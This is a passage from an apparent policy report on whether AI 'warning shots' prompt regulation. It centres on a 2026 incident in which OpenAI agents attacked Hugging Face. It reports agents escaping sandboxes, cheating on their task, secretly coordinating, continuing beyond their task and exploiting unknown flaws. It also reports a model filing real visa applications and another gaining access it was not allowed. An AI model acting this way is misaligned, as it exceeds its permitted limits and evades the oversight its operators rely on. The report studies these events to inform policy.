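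Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected for a different reason. He argued that AI systems cannot yet take over computers and stop people from shutting the systems down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face attack mostly supports him. OpenAI could stop its agents once staff decided to, but it had been slow to realise what they were doing, which a kill switch would not have fixed. A government power to order a shutdown would matter more if a company knew about a danger and refused to act.

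The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what Gates wants. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for tracking agents, identifying who built them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). But standards are usually voluntary unless another law requires companies to follow them.

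Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

### President Trump's changing position

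On 14 September Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had recently called for more government oversight. On 29 September he signed an accord with leaders of several AI companies at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

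In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Over two months, Trump went from denying there was much of a problem to accepting that someone should manage it, but his opposition to strong legal controls hardly changed.

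### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October and called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

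The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. That period began when the group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the deadline is about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss any new laws or rules. The headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that one of the task force's aims is to avoid too much regulation.

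By then it had already faced its first case. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and used that. The department did not process any of the applications.

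The task force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that the task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that kept quiet would risk angering the administration, which can be costly for a firm that wants government contracts, but it would not clearly be breaking a law.

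On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents while companies train and test agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set or weaken human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

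The unauthorised internet use that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably have counted as a control incident under the guidance. If OpenAI had chosen to follow the guidance, it would have had to preserve evidence, find the cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the work.

Hoefer also notes that a good company report records what failed and when staff knew about it, which is what a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want to know. A company that expects legal action or criticism therefore has a reason to write less down. The Philadelphia police, for example, criticised Anthropic for its delay in telling them about a false tip that another of its models had sent them in July. The company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

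*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent, reports that in mid-November the task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they reported serious incidents. This protection could lead companies to report many more near misses, which are the easiest incidents to keep to themselves. But it works best alongside a penalty for not reporting, and there was still none.

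The latest step came in early December, when the task force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This sets a deadline for one of the promises in the September accord.

### Australia, China and Europe

In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules.

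An Australian law could require foreign companies to report breaches quickly and punish those that didn't. Preventing another breach would be harder, because OpenAI trains and tests its agents outside Australia. Countries that host no leading AI company depend heavily on what the United States and China do.

Those two governments reached an understanding in September to share information about AI dangers. This is a weak control, but it could be a useful first step toward a treaty, which usually requires each rival to know something about what the other is doing.

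The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The British government's AI Security Institute continued to test new models and publish the results. This helps ministers see a danger but doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

### The midterm elections and the polls

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in the 3 November elections. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Giella suggests it may send Trump more AI bills. Before the elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so any strong AI law will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

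Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that voters had "sent an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech". He cited the group's own poll, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. The group campaigns for AI safety laws, so it had an interest in the answer. The result is weaker than it sounds because few people would say they want a candidate who opposes safety, and the figure doesn't show how many voters cared more about AI than about prices or health care. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, whatever the issues.

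In December, Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim and colleagues write for, published its own poll, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. This is a more demanding question because a slowdown has drawbacks. But voters who favour a slowdown may not choose a candidate on that basis.

Politicians seem to believe that the issue matters to voters, and that belief may affect what they do more than the polls do. Moran argued in Transformer that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards, and Representative Lori Trahan argued that Democrats should not wait until then.

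### The bills of early December

According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills then before Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

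The SAFE AI Act, published only as a discussion draft, goes further than the other bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. This brings it closer than the others to covering the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require the company to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim points out that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

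Hashim's main criticism of the draft is that most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law was enacted, but the tests for deciding when to use that power would come much later. The SAFE AI Act was also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it had just one.

### Why did the politics change?

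The incidents were one of several things that changed American politics in 2026, and some of the others came first. In May and June, the White House moved towards reviewing models because of what Mythos could do. Rapid gains in AI's abilities therefore explain the start of the shift better than the attack does, and would probably have led to some kind of federal review even without the attack.

The attack better explains what Congress proposed. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days, and Lieu justified the bill by saying that AI systems "can go rogue". In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack. Axios attributed the growing calls for public incident reports to the Hugging Face attack, a second case involving a German wiki, and the release of OpenAI's powerful Astra model. The repeated disclosures may have mattered more than any single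 case, which would fit the research suggesting that governments tend to act after experiencing a problem repeatedly.

Warnings from the industry also helped, because a senator can dismiss a campaigner more easily than the chief executives of the leading companies when they ask for oversight. These warnings are not a fully separate cause, since the executives were reacting to the incidents and to their own models' progress.

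Many voters had more ordinary reasons to dislike AI. Some feared for their jobs, and Rugaber and colleagues describe opposition from both parties' voters to the data centres that companies were building in their communities. These worries probably made voters more receptive to AI safety as an issue, without doing much to shape the bills. The bills listed here are mostly about shutting down, tracking or testing AI systems, whereas bills driven mainly by these worries would probably have focused on retraining, wages or electricity prices.

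In mid-November, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking, and some people took them as a sign of what AI could do. Clayton said officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another country, and the administration insisted that the outages were not linked. The outages came too late to explain the election or the summer's bills, but they may have added to the sense of urgency in December, since an event can alarm people about AI even when AI did not cause it.

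### How this bears on the two claims

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said in September in a story carried by ABC News. Congress's record since July fits his view so far. It has passed no AI legislation despite a clear warning, bills from both parties and companies asking for rules.

But four and a half months is a short time for Congress. It took about eight months to act after the elixir deaths of 1937, and it didn't act on the *Exxon Valdez* spill until the following year. If Congress takes that long after real disasters, the lack of a law by December is weak evidence about whether a warning can eventually produce one. The end of 2027 would be a fairer time to judge.

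The June export controls contradict the claim that a disaster is necessary more clearly than anything that happened after the attack. The government made a company withdraw two models because of a reported flaw, and nobody had to be hurt first. The controls were brief, and officials could use them only because an existing law gave them the power. Still, they show that a government can act quickly on a warning when it doesn't have to wait for a legislature.

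The sufficiency claim is harder to test with this episode because the incidents were warnings that caused little harm the public could see. A weak legal response to a warning does not show what Congress would do after an AI system had killed people. In the week after a deadly accident, Paul might not have objected to Kennedy's bill, and Trump might have signed it. ABC News noted that presidents and their opponents in Congress worked together quickly during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

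Congress would at least have more to work with now, because it has several bills that would let the government stop a model. But these bills might not fit the disaster. The two kill-switch bills depend on a company still being able to switch its system off. If someone killed thousands of people with the help of an open model downloaded and run on their own computers, no company could switch it off, and the White House's framework doesn't cover open models.

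## Would a serious warning come in time and be understood?

People who expect a disaster to bring AI under control assume it will happen while governments can still act, and that people will draw the right lesson from it. Either assumption could be wrong. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence on both, because security specialists, researchers and politicians almost immediately disagreed about what it meant.

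### Eight criteria for a useful warning

Some advocates of halting advanced AI development have proposed eight criteria for a successful warning. They worry mainly about superintelligence, so they count a warning as successful only if it leads to action strong enough to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

Five criteria concern the event itself. It must be *likely*, and it must be *timely*, meaning that a response could still work. It must be *visceral* enough to make a strong impression. It must be *sudden*, because people can get used to almost any slow change. And it must be *unexpected*, because an event that people had already predicted gives them little reason to change their minds.

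The other three concern the reaction. People must *attribute* the event to AI, whether or not AI caused it. The event must provoke *backlash* against further AI development rather than enthusiasm for more of it. Finally, there must be a *ready response*, meaning a worked-out policy with well-placed advocates, much like the ready proposal in Kingdon's account of policy windows.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But it might not be timely, because governments could spend years coping with the disease while companies kept developing AI. Attributing the pandemic to AI would be a bigger problem. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and a germ designed with AI's help might show no sign of AI's involvement. The company whose model was used might be able to supply the conversations, but only if it had kept them and was willing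 to give evidence against itself. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models. Even if investigators proved that AI was used, there might be little backlash, since governments would want to use AI to fight the disease.

A cyberattack on infrastructure would probably be easier to trace to AI, because an agent's speed can show that it isn't human. Whether the attack made an impression on the public would depend on how much it disrupted daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage, but the company shut down its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States.

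The advocates are less confident that such an attack would be unexpected, because experts have predicted one for years and smaller attacks may have made the idea familiar. They also expect any backlash to turn into demand for AI-powered defences. They conclude that an adequate response may well never follow from any warning, and that people should act now.

These criteria are demanding because the advocates want a halt. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would need much less backlash. The history of safety rules also gives some reason to doubt that a useful warning must be unexpected. Congress had argued about oil spills for fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, so another spill can't have surprised the people who wrote the law that followed.

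### How the Hugging Face incident measures up

The table gives a rough assessment of the two imagined disasters and the Hugging Face incident:

| Criterion | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very plausible | It happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | Probably | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | Weakly |
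| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain | Yes for the public |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if unusually severe | Yes for much of the public |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful | Some |
| Ready response | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation | Partly |

The incident was timely because OpenAI could still stop its agents. It was not very visceral because nobody was hurt and most people had never heard of the victim. Booth noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

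The incident surprised OpenAI's staff less than it surprised the public. An employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system after finding that the system had escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) described the incident as a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about AI for years.

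Nobody seriously disputed that AI carried out the attack, since OpenAI said so, but people disagreed about what had gone wrong. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated on the task it was given. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, quoted in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026), blamed the people who lowered the guardrails and kept the test running. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Ortutay and colleagues that the attack was a warning "to not make them smarter".

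These three readings are compatible, but they point to different remedies. Woodward's reading suggests designing better tasks and stronger sandboxes, Thomas's suggests holding companies responsible, and Soares's suggests a global agreement to stop. People who agree that AI caused an event may therefore still disagree about what to do.

The polls show widespread worry about AI but don't show that the incident caused it. In an October poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

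Quinnipiac also asked one question both before and after the attack. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%. This worry had therefore risen before the attack and did not rise further after it. But the question was about daily life, which an attack on a company that hosts AI models barely affected, so people could have become more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their answer.

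Two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, but the laws that states had already passed were poorly suited to the incident. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that their reporting thresholds were so high that companies would have to report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose this incident, but that requirement was removed before the incident occurred.

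### How the odds add up

The number of criteria matters because a warning could fail on any one of them. Leave aside the ready response, which depends more on preparation than on the event. Suppose, as an invented example, that a possible event has a 70% chance of meeting each of the other seven criteria, and that the criteria are independent, so that meeting one makes no difference to the chance of meeting another. The chance of meeting all seven is

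0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

A 70% chance on each criterion sounds fairly good, but this event would most likely fail as a warning. With ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all seven is

1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58, or about 58%, using the unrounded figure for a single event.

Both results assume the criteria are independent, which is doubtful because some tend to go together. A sudden event is more likely to be visceral, and one with an obvious AI cause is more likely to turn people against AI. These links raise the chance that a single event meets every criterion. If the seven criteria always held or failed together, that chance would be 70%.

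Other criteria conflict. An event that comes early, while AI systems are still easy to stop, will probably do less damage and so make less of an impression. The most likely events are also the ones that people most expect. These conflicts lower the chance that an event meets every criterion. That chance could even be zero, because each criterion fails 30% of the time and the failures could be spread so that at least one always occurs. The 8% figure is therefore only one point in a range from 0% to 70%.

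The ten events are not independent either, because the same voters, politicians and companies react to all of them. Suppose society is equally likely to be receptive or unreceptive to warnings, and each event has a 16% chance of success in a receptive society and a 0.5% chance in an unreceptive one. The average for one event is still about 8%, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls from 58% to about 44%. In the unreceptive society, that chance is only about 5%.

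People might also get used to AI failures. If each event were half as likely as the one before it to be a successful warning, ten events would give only about a 16% chance of at least one success. But research on focusing events suggests that governments often act only after experiencing a problem repeatedly. In that case, later events would be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and several partial warnings could succeed together even if none did alone. The calculation leaves out such combinations because it counts only events that meet every criterion by themselves.

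The missing eighth criterion, that a good policy is ready, affects all ten events at once. If there were a 70% chance that a good policy was ready, and it stayed ready throughout, the original 58% would fall to about 40%. Unlike with most of the other criteria, people can improve the chance of meeting this one before anything goes wrong.

### Would a superintelligence give any warning?

If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to the book Soares co-wrote, argues that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". An AI able to defeat humanity would also see that a clumsy attempt would get it shut down, so it would act only when it could win, and by then nobody could respond. Any disaster that people survive and learn from would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

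People might then learn a lesson that applies only to weak systems. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a weapon, for example, the AI's developer could say that it had been too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution was to build a smarter one. Even if that were true of this particular failure, it would still lead towards the systems that the supplement warns about most strongly.

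They also doubt that AI companies can learn from failures as well as other engineers. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could examine the wiring, the pure-oxygen atmosphere and the hatch, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. They changed the design, and later missions reached the moon. When an AI misbehaves, its developer can usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but cannot identify the faulty part.

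The argument about timing is persuasive for an AI that is vastly more capable than people and hostile to them. It is less relevant to whether weaker systems would give useful warnings first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but they did several things that would be dangerous in a stronger system, such as working together in secret and continuing after they recognised that they were outside their task.

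OpenAI also learned somewhat more from its investigation than the comparison with Apollo suggests. Besides the rewards for cheating, it found that unauthorised communication had become more common during training, probably because agents that were supposed to work alone had picked up habits from training for teamwork. Engineers can try to remove this plausible cause. But OpenAI still knows much less about its agents than NASA knew about its spacecraft, and it has yet to show that removing the cause would prevent a new kind of attack.

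### Early failures can look harmless

A second reason for doubt is that people may not take early failures seriously. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person can see a warning in a failure that another sees as a minor bug the company has already fixed. So someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot hasn't said which events would convince them.

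Gwern's main example is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney threatened users, some of them with death, but could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and shared them as jokes. Gwern compares this to a small child who threatens to kill a parent. Adults laugh because the child is weak and nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has the same reason to expect an AI system to turn out well.

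Near misses can be reassuring. Some people conclude from the Cold War's many nuclear near misses that the danger was exaggerated, since no nuclear war happened. NASA's managers reasoned similarly about the shuttle's eroded O-rings.

This report defines a warning shot as an event that reveals a danger and *could* prompt action, whether or not it does, which avoids part of Gwern's objection. But in practice people still have to recognize the event as a warning, and a company has a financial reason to prefer the explanation that it was a bug and has been fixed.

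The Hugging Face incident only partly fits his prediction. The attack was skilful, and the agents used previously unknown security flaws, so few people found it funny. But escapes had become familiar inside OpenAI, and staff there seem to have treated the early signs much as he would expect. The employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them".

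### People need to know what a warning would mean

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to colleagues who count on a future disaster to prompt action. They argue that an event works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next.

In one hypothetical case, an AI system that runs machines in intensive care units kills several thousand patients because it has concluded that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators identified the AI as the cause, months later, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Some might even argue about whether the patients should have been kept alive.

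In this example, thousands of people die and there is still no clear demand for control of AI. Once several hospitals had reported unexplained deaths, regulators and lawyers would probably look harder for a common cause than they do in the example, as doctors did with thalidomide. But the delay is realistic, and a policy window might have closed before they finished.

The events at OpenAI in May support the argument better than the imagined hospitals do. OpenAI says that when a team there first saw the agents' message board, people did not yet understand the wider implications. If specialists at a leading AI company with direct access to the evidence could miss its significance, a legislator reading a short news story could easily miss it too.

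Prior understanding does not have to be technical, though. The campaigners say ChatGPT alarmed many people in 2022 because nearly everyone already believed computers could not hold a conversation like that. Most of those people knew nothing about how the system worked.

Some evidence also suggests that a disaster might not change experts' minds much. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and other researchers brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their estimates. Sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of escalating disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage.

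It seems odd that a test result would change the sceptics' views more than 100,000 deaths would. They may have expected such disasters to provoke a strong public response, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. If so, their answers support the sufficiency claim. They were also predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

### The case for expecting many warnings

Other researchers expect AI systems to fail often and visibly long before any of them could take over. The disagreement goes back at least to Kokotajlo (2020). In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, he asked for examples of events that would make a substantial fraction of governments and AI researchers much more worried. To meet his high standard, an event would have to change the minds of more than half of the people who were then sceptical.

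He thought such events were unlikely. An AI that tried to take over and failed would have to be capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to win. He expected this range to be narrow, and thought an AI within it would probably realise it was not yet capable enough to win and wait.

A critic replied that the standard was too high, since even COVID-19 might not have changed that many minds about the danger of pandemics. He expected plenty of smaller failures that would look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. Most systems would usually work well, but occasional failures would make the news and convince more people that the problem was serious. He thought such failures would be absent only if nearly all AI systems wanted to take over and were patient enough to wait, and he put the chance of that at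 10–20%. Kokotajlo accepted that a series of small events could be as persuasive as a single large one, and was much more likely.

Later writers have added reasons to expect a warning, based on how companies now build AI. Developers replace their models every few months. A model that expects to be retrained might act before it is ready, because it may not get another chance. It might also wait, if it trusted its successors to share its goals. Models also have very uneven abilities. One that is very good at breaking into computers could badly misjudge how people will respond, and so fail in public. And if progress stalls for a while, partial failures will have more time to come to light.

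The events of 2026 mostly support the critic's view of how common failures would be. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. According to Booth, Anthropic learned that its Mythos model had gained access it wasn't supposed to have when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. OODA Loop's *The AI cybersecurity arms race is on* mentions similar events at Anthropic and Meta after the Hugging Face attack. Congress started drafting bills even though none of these events was an attempt to take over.

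The agents in the Hugging Face attack also showed uneven ability. They found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems but misjudged how OpenAI would score their answers. The failures also grew in steps, from the first notes in May to the attack in July, so OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

Frequent failures are useful only if someone notices them, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of its 19 cases months late. The critic himself raised a more worrying possibility, that developers might gradually remove every kind of failure they can see, until the only ones left come from systems that behave well while they are weak and wait for an opportunity. Incidents would then become rarer, which would look like progress. But a fall in incidents would be good news only if developers had fixed the causes, rather than just trained their models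 to stop showing the symptoms. The UK AI Security Institute has found that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes it harder to tell which of these has happened.

People therefore seem likely to get many warnings about the AI systems of the next few years. The evidence that they will get a warning about the most dangerous systems is weaker, because everything published so far comes from systems that people managed to catch.

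### How a disaster could speed up AI development

Even a warning that everyone notices could lead governments and companies to build more capable AI sooner, most directly through spending on defence. If attackers use AI to find flaws in software, defenders will want AI that finds the flaws first, and then AI that is better than whatever the attackers get next.

This reaction began within days of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called the attack the warning that security teams had been dreading, and a reason to prepare hospitals, banks and utilities for more capable AI. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for the quick release of a model that had taken part in the attack. In *Secure Everything*, the pseudonymous blogger xlr8harder called for a national project to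 use AI to find and fix flaws in American software, on the principle that "if it can hack it, it can fix it".

Defenders may also demand weaker safeguards. Fortune (2026) observed that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model, after an American one refused to help, drew even more attention than the attack. A reader could reasonably conclude that American models refuse too much. But a model that helps defenders more readily may also help attackers, unless its developer can tell the two groups apart.

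Spending on defence can be reasonable. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and a government cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Repairing software in advance would reduce the harm whatever happens to AI development. The repairs could use existing models, and xlr8harder was willing to accept less computing power for ordinary users so that more was available for this work. The project would speed up AI development mainly if governments paid for stronger new models or dropped other controls to get them sooner.

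Rivalry between states could also lead a country to respond to an AI disaster by building stronger AI. If a hostile government used AI to cut off a country's electricity, the country's citizens would probably direct most of their anger at that government and hardly any at AI. Their leaders could propose a treaty, but they would have little reason to trust the attacker to keep it. They would more likely pay for stronger AI of their own, and the attacker would see this and do the same. AI that worked well in a war could have a similar effect without any failure. Ukraine's military already credits robots with reducing casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%, and few armies would cut back on robots after seeing a figure like that.

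American policy after the incident shows some of the same reasoning. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump resisted slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. When he announced his task force in October, he said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). But he held similar views before the attack, so the attack didn't cause them. His government also agreed with China in September to share information about AI dangers.

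The public would not necessarily demand a race. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought it very important to compete with China. An attack by people using AI might change that balance more than an attack by AI agents acting alone, because people who worry about such misuse may want to keep AI away from enemies and criminals while their own side builds more of it. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about autonomous agents.

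The American response to the September 11 attacks shows that a country can react to a disaster in ways that have little to do with its cause. If Anyone Builds It points out that the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. The book draws the partly hopeful lesson that a small disaster caused by a weak AI could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one. By the same reasoning, officials who already want a faster AI programme could use the same disaster to get it.

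## Could preventing small accidents lead to a larger one?

If societies adopt strong controls only after a disaster, engineers who prevent small accidents may also prevent the events that would have alarmed people while AI was still weak enough to stop. Some philosophers go further and argue that safety work could make the eventual disaster worse simply by postponing it.

### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls. It is better not to give it to her, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

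They think AI may be in the same position. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will fail at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work makes AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

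If preventing small accidents leads to a larger one, it follows that people should not do the safety work that prevents them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the harm from a failure is the square of the system's power at the time. Without safety work, AI fails at power 3 and does 9 units of harm. With safety work, engineers catch the early faults, companies keep building, and AI fails at power 8, doing 64 units of harm, about seven times as much.

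Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They don't apply the reasoning to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel does not make later scalpels more dangerous. Aircraft maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger planes and so to deadlier crashes, but the benefits of air travel far outweigh that harm. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it was not a "failure" as they use the term.

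### Must AI fail?

An optimist would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as the person who writes the rule or the switch that cuts the power. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, much as smaller targets are harder for a dart player to hit, while causing damage takes no precision. The third is that if people use AI to improve safety, safety may repeatedly fall behind the danger and catch up again, and one period of being behind with a very powerful system could be enough for a disaster.

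These are good reasons to expect some risk every year, but failure is not certain if that risk falls fast enough. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a century and approaches 100% over longer periods. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of ever failing is only about 18%. The argument that safety and danger alternate is a reason to doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly.

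The argument can still hold if there is some doubt about the first premise. In the example, suppose safety work lowers the chance of ever failing from 100% to *p*. The expected harm is then 64*p*, which is less than 9 only if *p* is below about 14%, so safety work would have to prevent about six in seven failures to avoid increasing the expected harm. But if safety work let AI reach only power 4 before failing, a failure would do 16 units of harm, and any *p* below about 56% would reduce the expected harm. The result depends heavily on how much extra power the safety work makes possible.

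### Would a later failure be worse?

People could also try to limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, are valuable. But they expect damage to be much harder to undo than to cause, and deaths are irreversible.

They add that measures to limit damage might make the timing of failures less predictable, which increases the average harm when harm rises steeply with power. In the example, a failure that is sure to happen at power 8 does 64 units of harm. A failure that is equally likely to happen at power 4 or power 12 does 80 units on average, although the average power is still 8.

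They concede that some measures both prevent accidents and limit the harm from them. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab as she falls, so they might be worth having even if she fell from higher up. A sandbox with several barriers seems more like a handle than like chalk, because it makes an escape less likely and can also contain an agent that gets past the first barrier.

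The second premise would also be weaker if the harm had a limit. A climber who would die in a 200-foot fall is no worse off falling 300 feet. If the first AI failure would kill everyone whenever it came, postponing it would give people more years of life without increasing the harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the harm from AI might have no such limit, because some outcomes are worse than extinction.

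### Does safety work make AI more powerful?

Some evidence supports the third premise. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to make models behave better, but it arguably also made them reliable enough to sell. Anthropic's automated permission check may be a newer example, because this safeguard lets customers leave an agent running for longer.

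Some work described as safety research may not make AI any safer for its level of ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that if scores on a safety test closely follow a model's general ability, more capable models will probably score better even without safety work. It recommends that safety researchers focus on properties that do not improve with scale alone.

Not all safety work helps companies build more powerful AI. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that the main safety measure under debate is to pause or halt development, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful. The paper itself suggests that its conclusion might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Another reader remarked that companies seem to be rushing ahead even without promising ways to align AI. If they would build equally powerful AI without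 safety work, then that work isn't responsible for the added power, and it might still prevent some failures.

### What happens after the first failure?

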